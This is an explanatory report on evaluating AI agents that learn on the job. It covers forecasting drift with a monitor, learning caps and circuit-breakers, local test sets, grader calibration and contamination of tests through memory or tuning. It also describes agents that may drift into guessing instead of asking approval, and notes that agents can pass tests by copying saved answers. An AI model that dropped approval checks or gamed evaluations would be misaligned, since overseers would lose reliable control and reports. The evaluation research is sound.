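At the invented payments firm, an evaluator might run 60 copies of the same agent for 90 simulated days, giving each a different stream of refunds and requests. The evaluator could write some of the work in advance and have simulated colleagues create the rest in response to what the agent does. If the agent can choose its own next task, the test should let it. Every ten days, the evaluator switches off learning and gives each copy the same exam. One part tests whether the copy posts refunds correctly, and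 another tests whether it still asks for approval and protects customer data.

These records can train a monitor. One training example would combine a copy's notes on day 30, the work it received over the next ten days, and its examination results on day 40. Sixty copies would yield about 540 examples, from which the monitor would learn to predict how an agent in a given state will change. After deployment, it could warn the company that an agent is likely to change in an undesirable way, and it should also report how uncertain its forecast is. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose this monitor but don't report building it. The nearest precedent they cite is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behavior shifts as evidence accumulates within a conversation.

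The first of the two obstacles they name is sensitivity to small differences. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the weather, but they can't forecast it far ahead because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow exponentially. Something similar could happen to two copies of the payments agent. One sees a late refund just before talking with the treasury team and notes that it should ask treasury about such cases. The other sees the refund an hour after that conversation and notes that it should wait for the bank. Each note affects what the copy asks next, and by the third month the two may have quite different habits.

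If a gap of size g₀ between two copies grows at a rate λ, its size after time t is

g(t) = g₀ · e^(λt)

and it reaches a tolerable limit L after a time of ln(L / g₀) / λ. Suppose the gap doubles every week. A difference of one point on the examination becomes 16 points in four weeks. Measuring the agents ten times more precisely at the start would extend the useful forecast by only about 3.3 weeks.

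The second obstacle is that the agent may have several possible end states, which mathematicians call attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate this with the Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns and settles into one of them depending on where it starts. Runs that all begin near one pattern won't show the others. In an office, an agent that gets helpful replies in its first week may learn to keep asking before it acts, while one that gets no replies may learn to guess. If nobody corrects its guesses, it will record them as things that worked and guess more. Barres and colleagues warn that simulated coworkers may be more patient than real people. An evaluator who tests 60 copies with six patient simulated coworkers could see every copy learn to ask, and never discover that a busy finance department might teach the agent to guess within a week.

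Both problems are much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One pair of copies that drift apart proves sensitivity, and one bad run proves that a bad end state exists, but good runs can only put an upper bound on the risk. If 300 independent runs under realistic conditions all end well, the chance of a bad ending in ordinary use is probably below about 1 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. That figure depends on the simulated work resembling the real work, and it doesn't cover an attacker who feeds the agent misleading requests. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, how often either problem arises in actual agents is an open empirical question.

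### Can anyone simulate months of memory?

An evaluator could write 300 plausible notes and load them into an agent in an afternoon, but the sequence of events that produces real notes is much harder to fake. For example, an agent might post a refund to the wrong code in March, get a complaint from finance, and write itself a note to double-check refunds. The extra checking then delays a release in May, which leads the agent to write another note about telling the release manager earlier. Notes written independently lack this history, and an agent may behave differently with them. Producing notes with such a history requires running the agent through months of work, which may be impractical before a model's release and would have to be repeated for each kind of workplace.

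The length of the history seems to matter. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a study in which a language model repeatedly condensed its accumulated notes. The notes helped at first, but with further condensing, performance fell below that of an agent with no memory. The damage depended on how much had accumulated and couldn't be traced to one bad entry. A two-week test might end while the notes were still helping.

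An alternative to simulation is to test the deployed agent at regular intervals, with its actual memory. This makes the test realistic, but each round costs money and can only reveal problems that have already developed. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that testing after every change is infeasible for systems that adapt often and differently for each user. A company with one long-serving agent could probably afford a monthly test, but an outside evaluator couldn't run it alone because insiders would have to supply the correct answers.

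Another reply is to let agents learn only by writing text, so that an evaluator can delete an agent's notes and restore the version that passed its tests before release. Readable notes should also make it easier to spot a change in the agent's goals. The main doubt is whether developers will accept the restriction if agents that learn by changing their weights turn out to be better at difficult work. An evaluator could also read every note and still not foresee how 300 of them will together affect the agent's behavior.

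Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing agents whose learning is easier to predict. A developer could cap how much an agent may learn before it has to pass another test. The payments agent, for example, might add 30 notes and then stop until somebody has examined it. A circuit-breaker could pause learning, or undo the latest part of it, when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable. They also suggest contractive update rules, under which two copies of an agent with different pasts become more alike when they go through the same experiences. If each update cut the difference between them by 20 percent, about 11 percent of the original difference would remain after ten updates.

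Contraction can weaken local skill because, along with accidental differences, it erases old lessons that the work doesn't keep renewing. An agent built this way might forget a rule about year-end refunds by the following December. Caps and circuit-breakers look more promising for an employer, since they limit surprises without requiring the agent to forget, but Pacchiardi and colleagues propose all of these as research directions and haven't tested them.

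### What a good result licenses

Learning a new workplace is a general skill, so an outsider can measure it without access to any particular organization. If an agent discovers unstated rules at several invented companies, applies them in new combinations and drops them when they change, a buyer has good reason to expect it to learn the buyer's workplace faster than an agent that fails these tests. Even high scores on CoworkerBench and OfficeTown don't support that conclusion, because agents in those benchmarks never had to learn from one task to the next.

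Even a test of real learning doesn't show whether the payments agent's 300 notes are correct. Learning is also easier in an invented company than in a real one, because the designers make sure that the agent can discover every rule, and feedback is usually prompt and correct. At the payments company, a refund posted to the wrong code may go unnoticed until the end of the month, and a colleague may explain the rule incorrectly. An agent that can't learn under the easier conditions is a poor candidate for the job, provided the evaluator has checked that it can do the underlying work.

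The results also apply only to roughly the length of time tested. The learning tests described here last two days, five rounds, ten tasks or a few dozen questions, and none follows an agent for close to six months. They can help a company choose between two agents and plan the first weeks. For example, an evaluator might report that an agent typically needed three corrections to learn a rule at the invented firms, and kept applying an abolished rule to the next six cases. The payments company would then know to check the agent's first few refunds of each new kind, and at least the next six refunds whenever the partner bank changes its procedure.

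## Building a test set from the organization's own work

Only insiders can say whether a particular refund belongs under code 4417, so the payments company has to test that kind of knowledge itself. It needs a local test set of tasks drawn from its own work, with answers or grading criteria that insiders have set. To build one, it lists the decisions it cares about, samples past tasks that involved them, and asks insiders to write down what a correct result looks like. It then freezes the systems the agent will work in, runs each task several times, grades the results, and removes tasks as they go out of date.

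### OpenAI's data agent and its golden queries

OpenAI built such a test for an agent that answers employees' questions about company data. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that the collection held 70,000 datasets in January 2026, with more than 3,500 internal users. Many of the tables have similar columns, but one may include people who use a product without logging in while another leaves them out. An agent that picks the wrong table can report the wrong number even if its query is written correctly.

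The agent ran on GPT-5.2 and drew on six layers of context. The first covers the structure of each table, its links to other tables and the queries people have run on it. The second is experts' written descriptions. The third comes from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which reads the code that produces a table and works out what the table really contains. The fourth is a search over Slack, Google Docs and Notion, where employees record launches, incidents and the official definitions of metrics. The fifth is a memory store. The sixth is live queries to the data warehouse, which the agent uses when its other information is missing or stale.

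The memory store holds corrections that the agent could hardly work out from the other layers. In one case, the agent didn't know how to filter for a particular experiment, which required matching an exact string defined elsewhere in the company's systems. When a user makes a correction like this, the agent offers to save it, either for that user or for everyone.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the value of memory with two screenshots of an agent working on the same question, about daily logged-in users of ChatGPT's image generator. The agent took 1 minute 22 seconds with memory and hadn't finished after 22 minutes 41 seconds without it. The company chose this single question, and the screenshots don't show whether the answer was correct. An agent with a wrong note about which table to use would also answer quickly.

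To check correctness, the team wrote questions about important metrics and paired each with a "golden" query, written by hand in the database language SQL, that produces the right result. The test software asks the agent each question, runs the agent's query and the golden one, and gives both queries and their results to a grading model. The grader can accept a query worded differently or a result with a harmless extra column. The team runs these tests continually during development and uses them in production as an early warning.

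Unlike a stored number, a golden query keeps the expected answer up to date as the data grow, because it runs on the same current data as the agent's query. It still becomes outdated when a definition changes. If the payments company redefined an "unconfirmed" refund, the test would mark a correct agent wrong until somebody rewrote the golden query.

OpenAI's example is more useful as a design for a test than as evidence of how well the agent performs, because OpenAI didn't publish the agent's accuracy, the number of test questions, or how often employees get wrong answers. It also didn't publish how well the grading model agrees with human analysts, or whether any test question had already led to a saved correction. Emma Tang, who leads the team, told VentureBeat that the agent was often overconfident about having found the right table, and that it did better in tests when given less context,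 carefully chosen. The team estimated that the agent saves two to four hours per query. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the agent covered 90,000 datasets and ran on GPT-5.5, but it gives no accuracy figure either.

### Choosing decisions and sampling tasks

The payments company's list of decisions might include which code a refund goes to, whether a release can go out tonight, and who must approve a late change. For each decision, the company should note how often it comes up, how serious a mistake would be, and who inside the company can judge it.

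To estimate how often the agent succeeds at ordinary work, the company needs a random sample of that work. A random sample of 60 tasks may contain no example of a rare, expensive mistake, so the company also has to pick tasks where one could occur by hand. It should report the two results separately, because a combined score doesn't estimate the agent's success rate on either kind of task.

The agent's logs are a natural source of test tasks. For *Trace2Eval* (2026), Shi, Jie and colleagues collected 20,000 anonymized records of people's sessions with coding agents, taking roughly the same number from each day. They sorted the 14,603 that involved code by type of task, field, user's role and other features, then chose 129 tasks with a similar mix.

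*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) kept Meta developers' requests word for word, including the internal names and shorthand they often used without explanation. Explaining these terms would give away local knowledge to the agent being tested, as the added requirements in SWE-Bench Pro do.

Jha and colleagues selected 132 tasks from tens of thousands of code changes. They kept a request only if it was made in a single message, led to an approved change, and could be checked by automated tests. These tasks are probably tidier than everyday work, and they exclude requests that developers gave up on. An employer should add some abandoned and reversed tasks by hand, because the agent may have needed local skill most on those.

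### Writing the answers and criteria

A refund has one correct code, but a change to the settlement service can be right in many ways, so insiders have to write criteria for it instead of a single answer. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*. They built Alibaba's PACE-Bench from 43 development tasks in the company's records. Each task gives the agent the codebase as it stood before the work and a document describing what the business wants. The accepted changes were large, with a median of 1,465 lines across 15 files.

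One automated pass derived criteria from the requirements without access to the code, and another listed what the accepted code had changed without inferring why. Comparing the two lists helped remove incidental edits. Business experts who had taken no part in the earlier stages then chose the 43 tasks from 75 candidates and revised or removed 56 criteria. The final 750 criteria state which alternative implementations are acceptable. Each is weighted by its importance to the business and how directly a grader can check it.

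A model marks each criterion as covered, partial or missing, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ* and mark *yᵢ*, the score for a task is

score = 100 × Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

A task counts as complete only if it scores at least 95 and no criterion is missing. The best agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged 78.1 but completed only 6 of the 43 tasks. For an employer who wants finished work, the number of completed tasks is more useful than the average score.

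Liu and colleagues also graded the code that the company had originally accepted. It averaged 98.35 and fell short on 14 of the 750 criteria, and the experts confirmed that it had left out things the requirements asked for. If the payments company copied its answers from closed tickets, it would copy its employees' mistakes and could mark the agent wrong for following the rule. Insiders should write the answer from the rule, then compare it with how the ticket was actually resolved.

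Criteria can also require things the agent had no way of knowing. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method for building coding tests from Meta's accepted changes. Experts reviewed 58 of the grading model's verdicts and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the model had failed an agent for omitting details that were in the accepted code but not in the request. An insider should therefore be able to say, for every criterion, where the agent could have learned what it requires, whether from the request, the company's files, its own notes or a colleague it could ask.

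How much the request explains also affects the score. Eight models averaged 75.0 on PACE-Bench tasks where the agent had to infer fewer than a quarter of the criteria, and 56.8 where it had to infer more than half. In 32 of the 43 tasks, the requirements included clarifications that users had given later in the original conversation. This makes the comparison between agents fair, but those tasks don't test whether an agent would have asked for the clarifications.

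### Freezing the workplace

A test built from a March task needs a copy of the workplace as it was when the request arrived. For the payments company, that means the ledger, code, tickets and chat history from that moment, along with a stand-in for the partner bank that always gives the same replies. Testers should also save the agent's model version, software, permissions and memory store so that they can repeat the test later.

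Large companies can't always recreate the environment in which a past task was solved. According to Jha and colleagues, Meta's code search and similar services track the latest code, and some tools expire after as little as 30 days. The researchers therefore start from the current code and undo only the change that solved the task. They drop the task if later changes make that impossible.

Shi and colleagues rebuild the starting files from the record of a session, then replay the original agent's commands to see whether they produce the same output. A model rates how closely the outputs match on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rating was 0.92. The payments company could check its copy of the ledger the same way. If a query that returned 212 unconfirmed refunds in March returns 190 in the copy, the copy is incomplete.

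### Keeping the answers out of the agent's memory

An agent that has worked at the company for six months may already have done some of the test tasks. Suppose it posted a refund wrongly in March, and after finance corrected the error, the agent wrote a note about the case. If the same refund appears in the test, the agent can copy the answer from its note. The test tasks must therefore be more recent than the agent's memory. The company could save a snapshot of the memory store on August 31 and test the agent with that snapshot on requests that arrived in September. To use older tasks, it would have to restore a snapshot from before those tasks arrived.

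Splitting the records by date doesn't remove every overlap, because a September request may be nearly identical to one from August. *FocusMem* (2026), a study of memory for agents that operate websites and apps, hides any stored record that matches the test task's identifier, its content, or its instruction with the specific details blanked out. At the payments company, the instruction rule would treat a 40-euro refund for one shop and a 90-euro refund for another as the same task, and hide the notes that make the agent useful. If the company wants to know how well the agent will do next month's work, repeats belong in the test as often as they occur in the real work. The instruction rule suits a separate test of whether the agent can apply a lesson to an unfamiliar kind of case.

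The agent can also learn during the test. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that learning from one task to the next is legitimate. But if the tasks run out of date order, the agent may see a later task before the earlier one that influenced it. The company can run the tasks in date order or restore the memory snapshot after each one. Restoring the snapshot gives a cleaner measure of the agent as it was on a particular day.

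The agent can also find the answer with its search tools. Jha and colleagues removed requests that mentioned the identifier of the finished change, because the agent could use it to look up the solution in Meta's internal systems. At the payments company, the answer might be in a ticket's closing comment or a complaint from finance in the chat, so the search tools need the same cutoff date as the task.

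If a company trains the model on its own material, the model can also learn the test answers during training. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026), Finkler, Janssen and colleagues at IBM trained small models to complete unfinished code in two private codebases, one with 13 million lines and the other with 1.3 million. They worked with the developers to write 173 tests for the first and 156 for the second, and searched the training data to make sure the desired completions weren't in it.

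That search wasn't enough, because scores were still too high when the training data included other parts of a file from which the researchers had drawn a test. Developers' experience of using the model on new code suggested lower scores. The files were long, and code within a file was more alike than code in different files. The scores matched users' experience reasonably well only after the researchers excluded the entire source file from the training data. They don't report how much the scores had been inflated.

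Training still helped when the researchers excluded whole files. For function calls in the larger codebase, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn the closest-matching opening part of each completion into what the developer wrote. One model averaged 84 edits before training and 42 after. Giving the untrained model similar examples to consult only lowered the average to 82.

At the payments company, the equivalent of a source file may be an incident. One settlement outage could produce a dozen tickets, a long chat thread and four notes. If the outage began on August 30 and the last tickets arrived in September, the agent's notes from the first tickets could reveal the answers to the later ones. The company should leave all of the outage's tickets out of the test.

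### Running the tasks and reading the score

Results from a single run can be misleading. In one of Jarmak's experiments, one configuration of an agent led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks. After three runs of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035, and the task that had produced most of the original lead showed no difference.

An agent's average score can stay stable even when the quality of its work varies from run to run. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-Max three times on all 43 PACE-Bench tasks, and its average scores were 66.7, 65.4 and 65.4. It fully met 68.4 percent of the criteria in at least one run, but only 33.2 percent in all three. An employer who plans to let the agent work unattended needs to know the percentage it meets in every run.

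The number of tasks limits what any score can show. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the usual 95 percent margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If an agent succeeds on 80 percent of 60 tasks, the margin of error is 10.1 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 70 and 90 percent. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 246 tasks (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05²). If an insider spends half an hour on each task, 60 tasks take 30 hours and 246 take about 123.

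Serious failures need a different calculation, because the agent may not produce any during the test. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is about 3 percent, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is 5 percent. A clean record over 100 runs is therefore compatible with a failure rate near 3 percent, which would mean about 30 serious mistakes a month at a company that handles 1,000 refunds a month.

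| Independent tasks | Margin at an 80% score (points) | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.1 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 7.8 | 3.0% |
| 246 | 5.0 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.3% |

Running 180 different tasks once each is more informative than running 60 tasks three times each, since an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. If each of *n* tasks runs *m* times, and a share *r* of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, the runs give about as much information as *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent tasks. On two benchmarks related to their main study, Shahidi and colleagues found that 65 to 73 percent of the variation came from differences between tasks. With *r* at 0.7, running 60 tasks three times each is equivalent to running about 75 tasks once, and the margin of error only falls from 10.1 points to 9.1. Adding tasks is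 therefore the better way to make the average more precise, while repeated runs are mainly useful for measuring how consistent the agent is.

To compare two agents, the company should give both the same tasks and look at the ones that only one agent passes. Suppose the first agent passes 48 of 60 tasks and the second passes 40, with 12 passed only by the first and 4 only by the second. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8 percent of the time, so a 13-percentage-point lead isn't conclusive by the usual 5 percent standard. Jarmak advises deciding before the test how large a difference would change the decision, and giving no verdict if the test is too small to detect it.

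### Calibrating a model as grader

Ordinary software should grade whatever it can, such as whether a refund went to 4417. A model may have to judge the rest, including whether the agent gave a shop an accurate explanation or should have asked before acting. Before relying on the model's verdicts, the company has to check how well they match insiders' verdicts.

The insiders need to agree with one another before anyone compares the model with them. Two of them should grade the same answers separately, without seeing the model's verdicts. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when most answers are good. In an example from Jarmak, two people each accept 90 answers out of 100 and reject 10, and they agree on 90. With those habits, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

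κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two people agree only moderately. They should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the criteria and try again on new answers.

Shi and colleagues had two people score each piece of work and a third settle the final score. They then adjusted the model's instructions to match the human scores, which they kept fixed. If a company lets its insiders revise their scores after seeing the model's, agreement can rise because the insiders have moved towards the model.

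The calibration set also needs enough bad answers. If 2 percent of the agent's answers contain a serious mistake, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, which isn't enough to show how often the grader misses them. Suppose the company collects 40 bad answers and 80 good ones, and the grader rejects 32 of the bad ones and 12 of the good ones. It wrongly passes 20 percent of bad answers and correctly passes 85 percent of good ones. If it then passes 70 percent of the answers in the real test, the true share of good answers *p* satisfies

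0.70 = 0.85*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.77. The correction is rough, since an error rate based on 40 answers has a margin of about 12 points. The company must also keep these 120 answers out of the grader's instructions and examples, or the grader will look better than it is.

The grader in PACE-Bench agreed with an expert consensus on 95.2 percent of the 750 criteria, with a weighted kappa of 0.945. The figure is encouraging, but it probably overstates the grader's reliability. The three technical reviewers saw the grader's verdicts and the evidence it cited, and judged whether each verdict was justified. People may accept a plausible verdict they wouldn't have reached themselves. All 750 verdicts also concerned code from one model, so agreement might be lower for another agent's work.

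Agreement fell to 70.3 percent when Liu and colleagues removed the detailed criteria and left only short descriptions. The reviewers seem to have started from the full version's verdicts, which would bias the comparison in its favor. Still, the size of the drop suggests that much of the agreement depends on careful criteria, which is a reason to spend insiders' time on them.

Giving the grader deliberately bad work is a further check that takes little effort. Liu and colleagues gave their grader empty patches and unrelated patches, which scored 0, and patches that contained the expected names but no working code, which scored 4.03. Shahidi and colleagues tried a deliberately poor grader that was given only the agents' accounts of their own work, not the code. It still ranked the models in the expected order, but it passed 90 to 96 percent of each model's attempts. A grader can therefore produce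 a believable ranking even if it can't distinguish good work from bad. The payments company could submit a polished reconciliation in which every unconfirmed refund goes to 4410, and check whether the grader marks it down.

Changing the grader can change the scores even when the agent stays the same. When Shahidi and colleagues replaced the grading model with one from another company, the ranking of agents held but scores rose by about 11.5 points. The employer should recalibrate whenever it changes the grading model or the criteria. Between recalibrations, insiders should regularly check a sample of verdicts, including ones where the grader flagged no problem.

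### When engineers tune on the test

Alibaba's engineers used PACE-Bench to improve the software around the model. In one case, they found the agent filled its limited context with nearby files before it reached the file where the application starts, so it never connected its new code to the rest. They changed the software to supply different information at each stage of the work. Over three releases of the software, all using Opus 4.5, the average score on the 43 tasks rose from 59.4 to 61.3 and then to 63.0.

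Tuning to these 43 tasks may explain part of that rise, but we can't tell how much from the published results. The engineers diagnosed failures on the tasks, fixed what they found, and measured the improvement on the same tasks. Fixes that address a general weakness would also help with new work, but some may suit only these tasks. Liu and colleagues describe changes that sound general, but they don't report a test on new tasks.

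Chance could also explain much of the rise. When Qwen3.7-Max repeated the tasks with nothing changed, its score on a task typically varied by 8.8 points (one standard deviation). If Opus 4.5 varied as much and each release ran once, the difference between two releases would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points from this variation alone, which is as large as the whole rise. Each release fully completed only one task.

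The company's operating figures improved more clearly. Between February and August, median code adoption rose from 65 to 86 percent, and the average time to deliver a requirement fell from 30 days to 14. These figures come from live work, so fitting the software to 43 test tasks can't have produced them directly. But there was no comparison group, and other things may have changed at the company during that time.

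A second set of tasks that the engineers never see would help answer the question. In building their benchmarks, Shahidi and colleagues usually set aside a fifth of the tasks and made no repairs based on the results on them. After finishing, they drew new tasks and used them to test models and settings they hadn't used during construction. The payments company could let its engineers study 60 tasks and withhold another 60, reporting only the total score on the withheld ones. If the agent gained 10 points on the first set and 3 on the second, most of the gain would probably be specific to the tasks the engineers had studied, though with sets this small the gap could also be due to chance.

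An agent with a memory store can tune itself in the same way. If someone corrects its mistakes on the sealed tasks and it saves the corrections, those tasks are no longer useful for testing it. The company should run the test on a copy of the agent and delete the copy's new notes afterwards.

### Retiring tasks

Every task should carry a date, the name of the insider who wrote the answer, and the rule the answer depends on. When the partner bank changes its refund procedure, the company can then find all the affected tasks and rewrite or remove them. Otherwise an agent that follows the old procedure will score higher than one that has learned the new one. Some of the rewritten tasks are worth keeping because they show whether the agent has stopped applying the old rule.

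The company should also retire any task whose answer has reached the agent's notes and any sealed task that engineers have studied. It shouldn't drop a task just because its preferred agent keeps failing it. Shahidi and colleagues allowed their system to remove a task only for a defect in the task itself, which is a sensible rule for any team with an interest in the result.

Replacing tasks makes scores harder to compare over time. If the agent scores 80 percent in June and 72 percent on a new set in September, the new tasks may be harder. To find out, the company can restore June's version of the agent and run it on the September tasks. If that version also scores about 72 percent, the comparison shows little sign of drift, the gradual change in an agent's behavior or accuracy since its last test. The company should leave out tasks that depend on rules that changed over the summer, because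 June's version predates the changes.

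## Measuring how much of the skill was learned on site

Suppose the payments company's agent passes 78 percent of its local test set. That score doesn't measure how much of the skill the agent learned at the company, because a new copy of the same model with no notes might pass 75 percent or 20 percent.

If the new copy passes 75 percent, the developer's tests from before release still describe the agent fairly well, and losing the 300 notes would be a nuisance. If it passes 20 percent, those tests greatly understate the agent's skill, and a corrupted memory store would nearly stop the work. Replacing the model would also be riskier, because the result would depend on how well the new model used notes written by another model.

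### Comparing the agent with a memory-free copy

To measure how much of the agent's skill was learned on site, the company compares it with a memory-free copy, which has the same model version, software, tools and permissions but none of the accumulated memory. Both attempt the local test set and comparable outside tasks, such as refunds and bug fixes at another payments firm, real or invented. OpenAI made a very small comparison of this kind when it timed one question with and without memory.

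If A is the agent's success rate and M is the memory-free copy's, then

local gain = A(local) − M(local)

outside gain = A(outside) − M(outside)

specificity = local gain − outside gain

| Tasks | Agent with memory (%) | Memory-free copy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 78 | 52 | 26 |
| Outside | 61 | 63 | −2 |

In the terms used earlier for Becker's training, H is 26 and E is −2, so the specificity is 26 − (−2), or 28 points. Almost everything the agent learned at the company is therefore local skill.

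Subtracting the agent's outside score from its local score gives 17 points, which underestimates how much it learned on site because the local tasks are harder for a newcomer. The memory-free copy scores 11 points lower on them than on the outside tasks. Testing both agents on both sets of tasks cancels out this difference in difficulty.

The margins of error are wider than for a single score. Suppose each set has 200 tasks. On the local set, only the agent passes 64 of them and only the copy passes 12. On the outside set, the counts are 14 and 18. If *b* and *c* are these two counts and *n* is the number of tasks, the 95 percent margin on a gain is approximately

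margin = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

This gives 26 ± 7.7 points locally and −2 ± 5.5 outside. The specificity is 28 ± 9.5, so most of the learning is clearly local. The company can't tell whether the notes slightly hurt the agent elsewhere or make no difference.

The calculation is also unreliable when a set is too easy or too hard. If the copy passes 98 percent of the outside tasks, the outside gain can't exceed 2 percentage points, however much general skill the agent has picked up. Both sets need plenty of tasks that the copy sometimes fails.

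Tasks from outside the firm can come from the same industry or a different one. Some of what the agent learns may be specific to its industry rather than to one firm, as with McMaster and White's human workers. If the agent gains 10 points at another payments firm and none at a hospital, it has learned something about payments in general.

### What to take away from the copy

The company should wipe the copy's memory before every task, because otherwise it starts learning again. If the employer has retrained the model on its own work, the copy should also use the original weights. The company can leave context files in place to isolate what the agent taught itself, or remove them as well to measure everything that written guidance adds.

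The copy should keep its access to the company's files, chat and code, since those would survive the loss of the memory store. Its 52 percent therefore includes local facts it can look up. A company with excellent documentation may measure a small local gain even if its work is full of peculiar rules. The gain can also shrink if the agent has been adding what it learns to the company wiki, where the copy can read it.

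The agent with the higher score doesn't always have the larger gain. The *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard lists average reward and average gain separately. GPT-5.4 with its history in context has a higher reward than Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 (0.189 to 0.185) but a smaller gain (0.189 to 0.241). A buyer who wants the best results now would look at reward, but one who plans to keep an agent for a year also has reason to consider gain.

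### Changing a rule to see what the agent follows

A large local gain means the agent relies heavily on its notes, which is dangerous if it keeps relying on them after the facts change. The company can check this with a swap test. Insiders swap the roles of codes 4417 and 4410 in a sandbox copy of the company's systems, so that unconfirmed refunds now belong under 4410. They update the chart of accounts, the policy page and the ledger's settings to match, but leave the agent's notes unchanged. Then they give the agent some unconfirmed refunds to post. It will use 4410 if it reads the chart and 4417 if it repeats its notes.

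The memory-free copy should do the same tasks, since the agent might fail only because the new rule is hard to find. Suppose the copy posts 34 of 40 refunds correctly and the agent posts 14 correctly. The old notes then account for about 20 of the agent's errors. If the agent notices that its note contradicts the chart and asks finance which is right, the testers should count that separately, since it's probably what the company wants. They should also include some rules that haven't changed, because an agent that questions every note would do well on the swapped rules but be tiresome to work with.

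Some rules exist only in people's heads and in the agent's notes, so testers have no document to edit. Instead, a simulated colleague can announce a rule change in chat, and the testers can check whether the agent applies it a week later.

Some evidence suggests that old notes can be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a study in which the facts changed partway through. Afterwards, an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The payments agent could show a 26-point gain in August and a loss in September if the partner bank rewrote its procedures in between.

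### Context files on public code

Context files allow a simple version of the comparison, since a tester can delete the file and run the agent again. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues did this with four coding agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026). They tested the agents on 300 tasks from 11 popular Python repositories and 138 new tasks from 12 niche repositories whose developers had written context files. The agents worked with no context file, with an AI-generated one, or, in the niche repositories, with the developers' own.

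AI-generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 percent on the popular repositories and 2 percent on the niche ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 percent (p = 0.21). None of these changes was statistically significant. From the p-value, I estimate that the true benefit of the developers' files is unlikely to be much above 6 percent, far below the 26 points in the payments example. The AI-generated files also raised costs by 20 percent on the popular repositories and 23 percent on the niche ones.

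 The agents did follow the instructions in the files, and as a result they explored and tested more.

Two features of the study may have hidden a benefit of context files. A language model rewrote each niche task's description to include a precise specification, which may have supplied facts that a context file would otherwise have added. Patches were also judged only by tests, so an agent could break an unwritten convention without lowering its score if no test failed. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that context files are useful for stating unusual practices, and they advise developers to leave out whatever the project's README already covers.

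*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) tested two newer agents on 17 tasks from three public repositories, with 288 graded runs. In each run, the agent got no context, the full context file in every prompt, or wiki pages it could consult when it chose. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of runs with no context and 55.6 percent with either the full file or the wiki. Codex passed 58.8 percent with no context, 56.9 percent with the full file and 52.9 percent with the wiki.

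Khatri also examined the runs that came closest to passing. In one, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built the right optimization but introduced a bug. These agents lacked general skill, and knowing more about the repository would not have helped them.

One local fact did change how an agent worked. A repository's context file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per run. With the full file, it did so 2.44 times and finished about 24 percent sooner. These figures come from only five tasks and the difference could be chance, but it shows how a file might save time without making more patches correct.

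Khatri's experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect. By Khatri's simulation, it would have detected a 30-point difference only 57 percent of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Difficulty also varied by agent. Of the 15 tasks that both agents tried, six were borderline for only one of them, so a company should choose its test tasks using the agent it plans to test.

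### Meta's 59 files

Meta reached a more favorable conclusion in April 2026, using private code. Its engineers had used AI agents on a data pipeline of more than 4,100 files, and the agents often produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong. For example, two configuration modes use different names for the same field, and mixing up the names gives wrong output without an error. Dozens of values marked "deprecated" must also never be removed, because older data depend on them.

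The engineers used more than 50 specialized agents to read the code. For each module, an agent answered five questions, including what commonly causes builds to fail and what knowledge was hidden in code comments. Other agents condensed the answers into 59 context files of 25 to 35 lines each. Each file contained commands to copy, the few files that matter, the non-obvious rules and pointers to related modules. The work uncovered more than 50 rules that nobody had written down. In a preliminary trial on six tasks, agents with the context files used about 40 percent fewer tool calls and tokens.

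In its report, Meta responds to academic research in which AI-generated context files lowered success rates. It argues that the researchers used projects such as Django and matplotlib, which models already know from training, while its own code appears in no model's training data. The argument is sensible, but the niche repositories in Gloaguen and colleagues' study partly test it. AI-generated files didn't help there either, so obscurity alone doesn't seem to make a context file useful.

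Meta could still be right about its own pipeline. A niche public project may follow ordinary Python habits that any good programmer would guess, whereas nobody could guess that a "deprecated" value has to stay. The answer probably depends on how many of the rules an agent needs are both impossible to guess and hard to find in the code.

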